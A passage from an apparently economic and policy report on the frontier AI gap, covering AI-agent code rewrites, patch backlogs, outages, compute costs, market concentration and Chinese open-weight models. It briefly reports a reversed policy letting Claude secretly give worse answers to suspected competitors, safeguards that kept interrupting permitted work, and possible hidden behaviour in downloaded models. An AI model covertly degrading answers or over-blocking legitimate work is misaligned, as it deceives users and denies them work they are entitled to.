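|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
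| New Rust code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI cost | About $165,000 at customer prices | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time |

By these figures, Bun's translation was about nine times as fast as GitHub's, but the real difference was much smaller because the two projects were timed to different end points. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub put each component into use as it went and shipped 135 releases during the work. Bun's 11 days ended when the code passed its tests. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) found that the new Bun still had no official release on 27 July, 12 weeks after the project began. Anthropic had put it into its own product,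 Claude Code, on 17 June, and Willison (2026) confirmed in July that it was running on users' machines.

### Whether either project needed a private model

Bun's rewrite used Fable 5 before others could buy it, but Anthropic began selling the model on 9 June, five weeks after Sumner started. The US government's order then made it unavailable until the end of the month, so a competitor would have had to wait about eight weeks to use it reliably. Cost might be a bigger obstacle than the wait. The rewrite cost $15,000 a day at customer prices, which Lockwood considers far more than many open-source maintainers can afford.

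GitHub probably didn't need a private model. According to GitHub, it did the work with Copilot, which offers customers a choice of GPT and Claude models. GitHub could still have used a private model, because its owner, Microsoft, had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, though that access was for security work.

A smaller project gives clearer evidence about public models. In February 2026, a developer of the Ladybird web browser used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which anyone could buy, to translate part of its JavaScript engine into about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The developer steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts and required the new version's output to match the old version's byte for byte. The port caused no known regressions, according to the account that Willison (2026) quotes.

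Bun was about 30 times larger and took less time, but Sumner had a newer model, dozens of copies of it and a more automated method. To find out how much the model contributed, someone would have to give an older model the same files, tests and budget. Until then, there is little evidence that only a leading lab could do such work.

All three projects relied on a way to check the result. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program shows what the new one should do, although agents can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. A power company with 30-year-old control software and few tests would find a rewrite harder, even with the best model.

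### Why finding flaws is not fixing them

A company that knows of 10,000 flaws and can repair 200 a week needs 50 weeks to clear the backlog. If its model finds 100 new flaws a week in the meantime, the company needs 100 weeks, and if the model finds 200, the company never finishes. A model that is better at finding flaws therefore makes the backlog worse unless repairs speed up too.

Fixing a software flaw takes more steps than finding it. Someone has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything and release it, and then every user has to install it. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is "not quite as good" at fixing bugs as at exploiting them.

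Figures on how many AI-found flaws get fixed are incomplete. Mozilla fixed all 271 that it reported finding in Firefox with Mythos Preview, but it has paid staff who know the code. In the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned, maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws by May, according to Schneier, and Anthropic had not yet told them about hundreds of serious ones.

Bun shows that a backlog can build up even at a company with the best model. Lockwood counted the changes proposed by Bun's automated account that nobody had yet accepted or rejected. The number rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, about 67 a day. Not all of these changes repair flaws, and some may be duplicates, but the agents were proposing changes faster than the team was dealing with them.

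A company can shorten the wait by repairing the most dangerous flaws first. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that the software industry disclosed about 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to mid-November, and that attackers were known to have exploited only 1,363 of them. If a company could tell which 1.4% of its 10,000 flaws attackers would use, it could repair those within a week. It can't know this in advance, but a model that ranked flaws well might help it more than one that found another 10,000.

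### The outages of November 2026

Repairs can also cause failures, and even patches that are individually very safe can cause them regularly if there are enough patches. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If each patch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something at a particular bank, a figure invented for illustration, the bank would have about a 6% chance of at least one failure in a month with 60 patches and about a 70% chance in a month with 1,200.

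That month, a string of outages drew attention to this problem. The table is based on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other work tools failed worldwide | A server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
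| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the US stopped for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments were late | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and Apple Music went down for some users | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal classified network went offline | Scheduled maintenance |

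The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages had a common cause or came from a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI agents hadn't caused its failure. It had begun installing the faulty network fix over the summer but didn't say what the fix was for, so its outage may have been unrelated to security.

The link to AI is clearest at the NSA. In October, the authorities had urged organisations to fix flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. His remark is the only direct evidence of the link, though the agency's explanation, routine maintenance, is compatible with it because organisations often install patches during maintenance.

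Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports similar warnings from former security officials. Waiting is risky too, because attackers use language models to work out which flaw a new patch repairs. If an organisation spends three weeks testing the patch, attackers can exploit the flaw during that time.

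A strong model could help by testing a patch on a copy of the system first. There is little evidence so far that having one prevents outages. Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase had had access to Mythos Preview since April as Glasswing partners, and all three had outages in November. They may have used it only to look for security flaws, and nobody knows how many failures it prevented, so the outages don't show that the model was useless.

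### What labs need from their suppliers

A lab's best model can't run if the power or the network fails. Google has its own cloud and designs its own chips, but Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from other companies, and all three depend on outside manufacturers for chips. Labs even make deals for capacity with direct competitors, such as the data-centre deal between Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok (Willison, May 2026).

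Better software can only partly make up for unreliable suppliers. Suppose a lab's service needs its own software, a cloud provider, a network provider and electricity, and each of these works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all four work at once 99.6% of the time (0.999^4), and the service is down for about 35 hours a year. A model that made the lab's own software perfect would reduce the downtime only to about 26 hours.

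On 18 November 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's network made ChatGPT, Claude and many other websites unreachable for hours. An oversized configuration file had crashed Cloudflare's traffic software. The part that crashed was written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors but doesn't stop a program from shutting down when it gets data it can't handle.

A leading lab may still make better use of what its suppliers provide. Faster code, like the code Astra wrote for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, lets a company serve more customers with the same electricity. This helps when electricity is short, but it doesn't replace a generator when a data centre has no power.

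### What customers need from the labs

Customers depend on the lab and all of these suppliers. If an outage lasts a day, a company that uses AI to answer support calls can have people answer them instead, provided it still employs enough of them. A company that uses AI agents to watch its servers at night may not notice a fault until morning.

Customers can protect themselves against outages by using a second lab. If two labs are each down for 35 hours a year and share no suppliers, a customer that can switch between them would lose both for only about eight minutes a year. If both labs depend on the same network provider, and it works 99.9% of the time, the customer would lose both for nearly nine hours a year. During the Cloudflare fault, a company that had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude as a precaution could have lost access to both.

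Switching may also mean using a worse or more expensive model. In GitHub's tests of Copilot, Claude Opus completed the most tasks, but GPT models completed tasks at the lowest cost. A customer also has to check that its instructions and tools work with both models.

Interruptions caused by policy changes can last much longer than those caused by technical faults. The June order took Fable 5 away from every customer for about two weeks, longer than the whole Bun translation took. A team halfway through a similar project would have had to stop or continue with a weaker model. A model from a second US lab would have helped in June, but might not if a future order covered the whole industry. An open-weight model on the customer's own machines would keep working in either case, though it would be some months behind.

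AI can make companies less dependent on older technology. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, said that programming languages used to lock companies in but increasingly don't. He said Bun, for example, could probably switch to another language in a week or two. But a company that needs a lab's model to switch languages depends on that lab instead.

A company that uses a model to rewrite its code may also need that model to maintain it. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new code. Sumner says Bun's new code feels very similar to the old, which should help Bun's team repair it by hand. But if the original programmers have left and the AI service is down when the program fails, the engineers on duty will have to find the fault in code that nobody at the company has read.

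## Whether money can close the gap

A company without the best model can try to catch up by spending money. It can buy access to public models the same day, but chips and electricity take months or years to obtain, and leading labs don't sell their unreleased models or unpublished methods.

### What a large budget buys at once

By OpenAI's figures, an outside organization whose researchers used AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher would pay about $150,000 a year for each of them, or $150 million for a team of 1,000. For comparison, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A large technology company can easily afford $150 million, so the price of tokens doesn't explain why such companies are behind. A university department with 20 researchers would need $3 million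 a year, which would be much harder for it to find.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the models' outputs to build competing models. Rivals can still be customers, though, and Meta uses Claude heavily. Anthropic once had a policy under which Claude could give worse answers, without telling the user, if the user seemed to be training a competing model. It reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, according to the essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. A rival that relies on another lab's model can't easily tell whether it is getting the best answers the model can produce.

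A developer with money can also rent chips quickly if somebody has them to spare. Researchers often measure computing power in *H100-equivalents*, after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Its spending rose by roughly two thirds from the first quarter to the second.

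Buying computing power in a hurry has drawbacks. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in one quarter on short-term computing power that cost more than its long-term contracts. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, supplies Anthropic with chips, but either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first agreement. Anthropic could then lose those chips before their replacements are ready.

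### Why chips and power take longer

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that Google spent $130 million on computing to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, and research showing that such spending had been roughly tripling every year. Three more years of that growth would bring the cost to about $3.8 billion in 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but it fits the claim in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a new frontier model now costs billions in total.

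A lab also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's rough estimates of how much computing power the richest developers had at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million |
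| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| Meta | Roughly 1 million |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 |

The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain because both companies also use their chips for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people.

OpenAI's data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power at that time, and Anthropic's about 1.4 GW. Anthropic's capacity should reach 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028, according to *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, The Information reports. A rival would therefore have to add 4.5 GW in 2027, at a cost of up to $225 billion, to avoid falling further behind Anthropic in capacity.

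Anthropic's expansion gives an idea of how long this takes. The company announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025. By August 2026, the first racks of Google's AI chips were starting to operate, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The rest were due in stages, and lenders expected to have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for chips by summer 2027. On that schedule, Anthropic will have waited more than a year and a half for about 70% of one large order, even though it already had customers, suppliers and willing lenders.

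Finding a site with a large power connection, permits and a builder takes longer than installing the chips, which took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. To save time, Anthropic's cloud partner Fluidstack is leasing five sites from several developers so that work can go ahead on all of them at once. A newcomer would have to find sites that nobody else has taken.

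Local opposition makes such sites scarcer. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. The votes probably hurt newcomers more than companies that already hold permits, because permitted sites become more valuable when new ones are harder to build.

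Anthropic has started to buy its own power plants, committing $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators and their installation (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic buys US$3.4B in generators for AI data centers*). That is $2 billion per gigawatt, or about 4% of Huang's estimate for the whole data centre. Doubling the price of generators would therefore raise the total cost by only 4%, while a lack of power would leave the other $48 billion of equipment per gigawatt idle.

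The economist Akimitsu (2026) makes the same argument about the whole supply chain in *Artificial Intelligence*. One company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, another does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that joins a chip to its memory, and three make essentially all of the fast memory. Each input is a small part of the final cost, so the danger for a buyer is being unable to get it. A rival can get its orders filled sooner by offering these suppliers more money, but total production won't rise much until the suppliers build new factories.

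### Whether lenders or suppliers set the limit

People in the industry disagree about whether money is scarce. After holding a panel discussion with executives from three smaller cloud companies, The Information described capital, rather than computing power, as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI concludes that financing probably won't be the immediate limit for leading labs. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's chips and data centres, although the company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan.

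Both can be right, because Anthropic had help that a smaller company might not get. Broadcom, which benefits when developers use more of Google's chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that debt carries 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support carries 8.5%, partly because those lenders would also be repaid last. On $24 billion of debt, the higher rate would add $660 million a year in interest. A newcomer without such a backer would pay more and might not be able to borrow that much.

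A successful lab may also use up little of the cash it raises. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Customers' payments and long-term leases covered most of the rest of its spending. Anthropic's future commitments are much larger, at about $800 billion by Mowshowitz's count and $542 billion to $567 billion by Forlini's. The difference is close to the $246 billion of SpaceX deals and data-centre leases that Forlini lists separately, so the two totals may count different contracts. OpenAI's commitments came to about $750 billion in September, by Parekh's count.

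A challenger would have to make similar promises before it had a model to sell. If the model then failed to attract customers, the challenger would still owe the rent.

### How fixed costs favour large labs

Korinek and Vipra explain why these costs push the market towards a few large companies. A lab pays a very large sum to train a model, less to adapt it to each field, and relatively little to produce each answer. The training cost is the same whether the lab has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

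Suppose two labs each spend $4 billion on a model, and serving a customer costs each lab $60 a year. A lab with 100 million customers has to charge $100 a year to break even, while one with 10 million has to charge $460. The smaller lab would lose money at prices that earned the larger one a profit, even if its model was just as good.

A lab with a general-purpose model can also spread its training costs over many markets, because the same model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday. A company that sells only a legal assistant would have to recover the cost of a frontier model from lawyers alone, so most such companies pay to use another developer's model.

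Rising training costs reduce the number of labs that can survive in a market of a given size. If customers pay $20 billion a year beyond the cost of serving them, the market can support five labs that each spend $4 billion on training. If each lab has to spend $12 billion, the market can support only one. But if the market also triples, it can still support five. Korinek and Vipra call rising training costs a force towards *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They leave open whether costs or revenue will grow faster.

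So far, revenue has probably grown faster than training costs, which had been tripling each year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about fivefold in five months, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by the following May, according to Epoch AI. The market therefore seems to have room for several leading labs, though not necessarily for a newcomer, since Anthropic already had one of the best models.

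One objection is that labs have to spend more on computing power as they win more customers (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). If serving customers made up most of a lab's costs, large labs would have less of an advantage over small ones.

Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing power, according to Forlini. The investment firm whose letter Patel cited estimated that over 70% of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments and the company's own use. The letter may describe a different period, but if the share was the same that quarter, the computing power used to serve customers cost less than $1.7 billion, or about 15% of revenue. This rough estimate fits Korinek and Vipra's account better than the objection.

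Other features of the market help newcomers. A ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up, unlike a social network user. Labs can learn from their users' conversations, though Korinek and Vipra say this isn't the main source of better models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a firm that is behind can narrow the gap if extra data soon stops being useful.

### What leading labs don't sell

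A rival can't buy a lab's internal model, which isn't for sale, or the methods behind it, which labs have largely stopped publishing. Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone monopoly AT&T, shows how long a company can keep useful inventions to itself. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) says that Bell Labs invented an answering machine and a speakerphone, but AT&T held them back because it feared they would harm its business. Many of the lab's discoveries became usable technologies only after a 1956 legal settlement forced AT&T to license its patents.

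AI methods may be easier to rediscover than Corrigan's example suggests, since several labs work on the same problems with similar tools. But a rival that rediscovers a method also has to pay for the attempts that fail. Suppose a lab tests 50 ideas at $20 million each and five of them work. The lab has spent $1 billion, while a competitor that knew which five to test would have spent $100 million. A list of the 45 failures could therefore save a competitor up to $900 million. Korinek and Vipra note that estimates of training costs usually leave out such trial runs, so these estimates understate what a newcomer has to spend.

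Some of a lab's advantage is in software that only its own staff use. Anthropic has a program that divides its work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. Forlini quotes the company as saying the program took "years of significant investment to build". AI agents could help a rival write something similar much faster, as they did with the Rust rewrites. But those projects started from a working program that the agents could copy, and a rival wouldn't have Anthropic's program to copy.

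Money can hire some of the people who have experience training the most capable models. They are scarce, and gaining the experience takes years, so a newcomer usually has to hire them from the leaders and pay extra to persuade them to move. Researchers also like to work where there are plenty of chips and good colleagues, so a company that has neither must pay even more. In March 2024, Microsoft paid $650 million in a licensing deal with the startup Inflection AI and hired most of its staff, including co-founders. Amazon and Google made similar deals with other startups that year.

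These deals can solve part of the problem by bringing over a group that has already worked together. They have succeeded with small startups that were struggling to pay for larger models. A company could hardly hire most of the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI this way, because they already have large budgets and strong models. Hiring a few of them brings in their skills and what they remember, but not the lab's code, records or next model.

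### How well-funded challengers did

Google is the clearest case of a rich company that caught up. Korinek and Vipra write that the success of language models surprised Google, yet in early August 2024, 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, it briefly ranked first on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. It is still one of the leading labs. But Google had more than money, since its researchers had invented the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, and it already made its own AI chips and owned DeepMind.

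Elon Musk's xAI started with much less. Musk founded it in March 2023, and by August 2024 its model Grok-2 ranked third on the same leaderboard. Users would have preferred OpenAI's top model to Grok-2 only about 57% of the time, according to the leaderboard's formula. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

xAI didn't stay as close. By late 2026 it was not among the leading labs, and it was renting out a large share of its chips. Colossus 1 alone made up more than half of the computing power it had in its two main data centres at the end of 2025. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to be the main thing that held xAI back. If it had had a model as popular as Claude, it could probably have earned more by using the chips itself. The rental isn't proof that xAI has given up, though, because it also planned to expand Colossus 2 to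 about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

Meta has spent heavily for longer. Its first Llama model, released in February 2023, was clearly behind the best. In November 2024, Llama 3.1 put Meta among the top ten developers on the leaderboard, but OpenAI's best model would have beaten Llama 3.1 about 60% of the time. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more AI chips than OpenAI rented, but in mid-2025 it used about half of its computing power to recommend posts and advertisements.

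In late 2025, Meta made frontier AI a much higher priority. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers very large pay packages, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, four points below the best public model. Meta took more than three years from the first Llama to get that close. A late start and competing uses for its chips probably account for some of this time, and the hiring suggests that Meta thought it lacked the right people.

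Microsoft mostly chose to buy access to models, investing nearly $14 billion in OpenAI and building its products on GPT-4. It was also developing its own models by 2024, but none ranked among the top four developers' models that November, and in 2026 GitHub's Copilot still offered customers GPT and Claude models. Microsoft had little reason to spend billions on copying a model it could already use, so its record is a poor test of what it could have built with its money.

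These companies' records suggest that in one and a half to three years, a very rich developer can get within a few months of the leaders. Google has stayed that close. xAI and Meta found it harder to keep up than to get close, though neither seems to have been short of money.

### How Chinese labs came close with fewer chips

In April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 152. Meta's Muse Spark, released the same month, scored three points higher, a difference within the margin of error. Yet Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. By Abiri's figures, the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China a year earlier, so Meta alone may have had as much as all Chinese companies together, and Moonshot had only part of China's share. Z.ai, too, was only about half a year behind on security tests, with less than a tenth of Anthropic's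 computing budget.

Matching a capability level that another developer has already passed costs much less than reaching it first. If leaders' training budgets triple every year, a developer six months behind is trying to match a model that the leaders trained with about 57% of their current budget. The follower needs even less than that because chips and methods have improved in those six months. It can save more through distillation and by skipping experiments that others have shown to be a waste of money.

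Chips still matter. Chinese labs have come close to the lead without taking it, and copying works only while there is a better model to learn from. A developer that wanted to be first would have to pay for its own failed experiments. Closing the last few months of the gap may therefore cost more than closing the rest.

Meta had many more chips than Moonshot but got only a slightly better model in April. Meta was probably less efficient or lost time reorganising, and a rich company can make either mistake. Moonshot had a good team and investment from large technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, so its success doesn't show that another company could copy its approach just by having less money.

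### Why the leaders are short of chips too

Money let other developers reach the frontier in 2023 and 2024. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, first reached the top of the leaderboard in March 2024.

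OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, and outside forecasters expected 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. A newcomer would then need about nine times as much power to match OpenAI as it would have two years earlier. Chips are still available, because the five richest developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But Anthropic and OpenAI are taking a growing share. In an example from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% and grow by a third more than the rest of the world each year, which would give them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

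The leaders don't have enough chips either. In April 2026, Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages because its servers couldn't keep up with demand, according to Axios. That same month, Anthropic said it was holding back Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Schneier on Security suggested another reason: Mythos was very expensive to run, and Anthropic didn't seem to have the resources for a general release.

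The order of events partly supports this explanation. Anthropic began signing deals for SpaceX's chips in May and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, in June. Even then, it was unsure how long it could include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions. But a chip shortage can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic kept the hacking abilities restricted after it had more chips, and passing a small share of requests to a weaker model would save little computing power.

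If a shortage does limit some releases, more chips could bring the public closer to the leaders. Parekh quotes The Information's view that every server Anthropic adds sooner "could be wildly profitable", which gives the company a strong reason to sell more of what it has. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic could therefore give new chips to its own researchers, and customers would then wait just as long for its best model.

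The shortage also limits what the leaders can buy. Anthropic has $131 billion and still pays extra for short-term access to chips. Its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, develop AI products that compete with its own. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first and learn from its orders how much computing power it uses. This is less of a problem for rivals that own data centres, such as Google and Meta. They have a better chance of catching up than companies with only cash, provided they can also find people who can use the chips well.

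## What the gap does to markets and what is proposed about it

Few companies can afford to build a frontier model, but customers who only want to use a strong one can choose from many suppliers. The gap harms competition more if the leading labs stop selling their best models or sell them only inside their own products.

### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares:

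HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one firm's share, written as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Because the shares are squared, one firm with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, about the score of five or six equal firms.

Akimitsu used the index to compare the markets in the AI supply chain as they stood in July 2026.

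| Market | What the shares count | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by developer | Models in 2025 | About 490 |
| Frontier models, by provider | Use on OpenRouter | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Revenue | 1,410 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | Sales by firm | 4,174 |
| Frontier models, by country | Models in 2026, up to July | About 5,539 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Sales by firm | 8,100 |
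| Gallium, a metal used in chips | Production by country | 9,804 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Sales by firm | About 10,000 |

OpenRouter is a service that passes programmers' requests to many companies' models. A dozen providers shared most of its traffic, and the largest had 19%. By this measure, model development is the least concentrated part of the supply chain.

The models come from very few countries, though. Of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counted in 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. The score by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the latest figure covers only 23 models. A split of 16, six and one among three countries would produce exactly that score, and moving three models from the first country to the second would lower it to about 4,700. The recent rise is therefore uncertain, although the United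 States and China clearly dominate. A customer who switches from one American lab to another still depends on decisions made in Washington.

### What the index leaves out

OpenRouter attracts programmers who like to switch between models. A bank with a direct contract with Anthropic doesn't appear in OpenRouter's figures. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of the activity there in July and US developers had 33%, but if the American models cost ten times as much for the same amount of use, US developers would have earned about 83% of the revenue.

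Neither measure includes unreleased models, however much their owners gain from them. According to the letter Patel cited, about a third of all Claude usage was Anthropic's own, and none of that would show up on OpenRouter.

The index can even fall while the gap widens. Suppose a leading lab has 40% of the market and three rivals have 20% each, which gives a score of 2,800. The lab then keeps its next model in-house, and some customers leave for rivals that have caught up with its public one. If all four firms end up with 25%, the score drops to 2,500, which suggests a more competitive market even though the unreleased model has put the lab further ahead.

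Akimitsu also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration isn't by itself a reliable measure of market power. For AI models, it would help to know how much worse off customers would be if they had to switch to the next-best supplier. A company that uses a model to sort emails would hardly notice the change, while a security firm might lose a lot.

### When a lab competes with its customers

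Many startups build products on a leading lab's model, and the lab can sell a similar product itself. Anthropic already sells Claude Security, and in its newsroom it describes Claude Science as an app that gives researchers access to computing power and combines the tools they use most.

The lab has a cost advantage in such a contest. Suppose an app uses $50 worth of Anthropic's tokens per customer each month. A startup pays the full $50. By the rough estimate in the previous section, serving customers costs Anthropic about 15% of what it charges them, so it would spend about $7.50 on the same tokens. Anthropic could sell the app for $40 and make money, while the startup would lose money at that price even if it had no other expenses.

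This can be good for customers, at least at first, because a lab that sells directly to scientists adds only one profit margin. Akimitsu describes a 1950 result by the economist Joseph Spengler, who showed that two monopolies, one supplying the other, charge more and produce less than a single company that does both jobs, because each adds its own margin.

Startups can also protect themselves as long as several labs sell similar models, since one that gets a bad deal from Anthropic can switch to OpenAI or run an open-weight model. This doesn't work if the lab's own product uses a model that nobody else can buy. Economists call it *foreclosure* when a company uses its control of an essential input to shut out competitors further down the supply chain. The option Mills reported, in which labs would offer their unreleased models only through particular science or business products, could have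 this effect even if the labs' motive were safety. For example, a startup that makes software for chemists would have to compete with a product built on a better model than it could buy.

### Why buyers turn to Chinese open-weight models

Some American companies have already reduced their dependence on the leading labs. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on companies that use Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

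Safeguards are another reason for customers to leave. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said its users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because the safeguards kept interrupting their work. Anthropic responded in September by reducing interruptions to medical and biology questions by 85%, and to cybersecurity work by roughly 60% for some users. Anthropic can withstand losing some customers this way, but competition from models with fewer restrictions evidently affects how strict it is.

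These buyers care less about the gap than about price. A delivery company that is satisfied with a model three months behind the best has little reason to pay several times as much for the newest one. This limits what the leading labs can charge for ordinary work and makes them depend more on customers with the hardest problems.

The House chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing Chinese models later would take years. They want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't have to send data to China, but it can't easily check whether training left hidden behaviour in the model.

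A ban would widen the gap for the companies it covered. A contractor that had to switch from the best Chinese open-weight model to the best American one in early December would have lost about three months of progress or had to pay a leading lab.

### Why a company might turn down a better model

Companies can also fall behind because they don't dare to use what they could buy. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security:

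profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here α is how widely the company uses AI, θ is the model's capability, μ is how well the company has organised itself to benefit from AI, d is its security spending, and λ sets how much damage a break-in does. The first two terms are the benefit of using AI minus the cost of reorganising work around it. The third is the chance of a break-in, α/(α + d), multiplied by the damage, λαθ.

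An attacker who takes control of a more capable model can do more damage, assuming companies tend to give better models access to more data and systems and let them make more decisions. The attacker gains that access and control over those decisions.

If the company chooses its security spending sensibly, and λθ is at least 1, its best level of use works out as

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

A better model then increases use only if θ is greater than λ. If θ is less than λ, the extra danger outweighs the extra benefit, and the company should use AI less as the model improves. The table shows an example with λ = 4 and μ = 5. In the last column, the company gives every model the same access as the weakest one.

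| Capability (θ) | Best level of use | Security spending | Profit | Best level of use with fixed access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 15 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 16 | 6 | 42 | 18 | 18 |

When capability rises from 1 to 4, the company uses AI a third less, spends twice as much on security and earns less than half the profit. If it could choose, it would keep the old model until a model with capability above 9 came out.

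The last column shows how to avoid the problem. A hospital that lets an AI model read only the records it needs for each task can benefit from every improvement in the model. But Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. Choi also accepts that such surveys don't show that better models get more access, as Choi's model assumes.

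If the assumption is right, giving a bank access to the best model won't help much until the bank can control what the model does. Governments could therefore narrow the gap in use without changing who has the best model, for example by paying for better access controls in hospitals. Choi adds that break-ins harm people outside the company that is attacked, so companies acting in their own interest will spend too little on such controls.

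### Waiting periods

Several proposals target the labs directly. Some aim at *pacing the frontier*, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AI above a given capability level appears in a country or worldwide.

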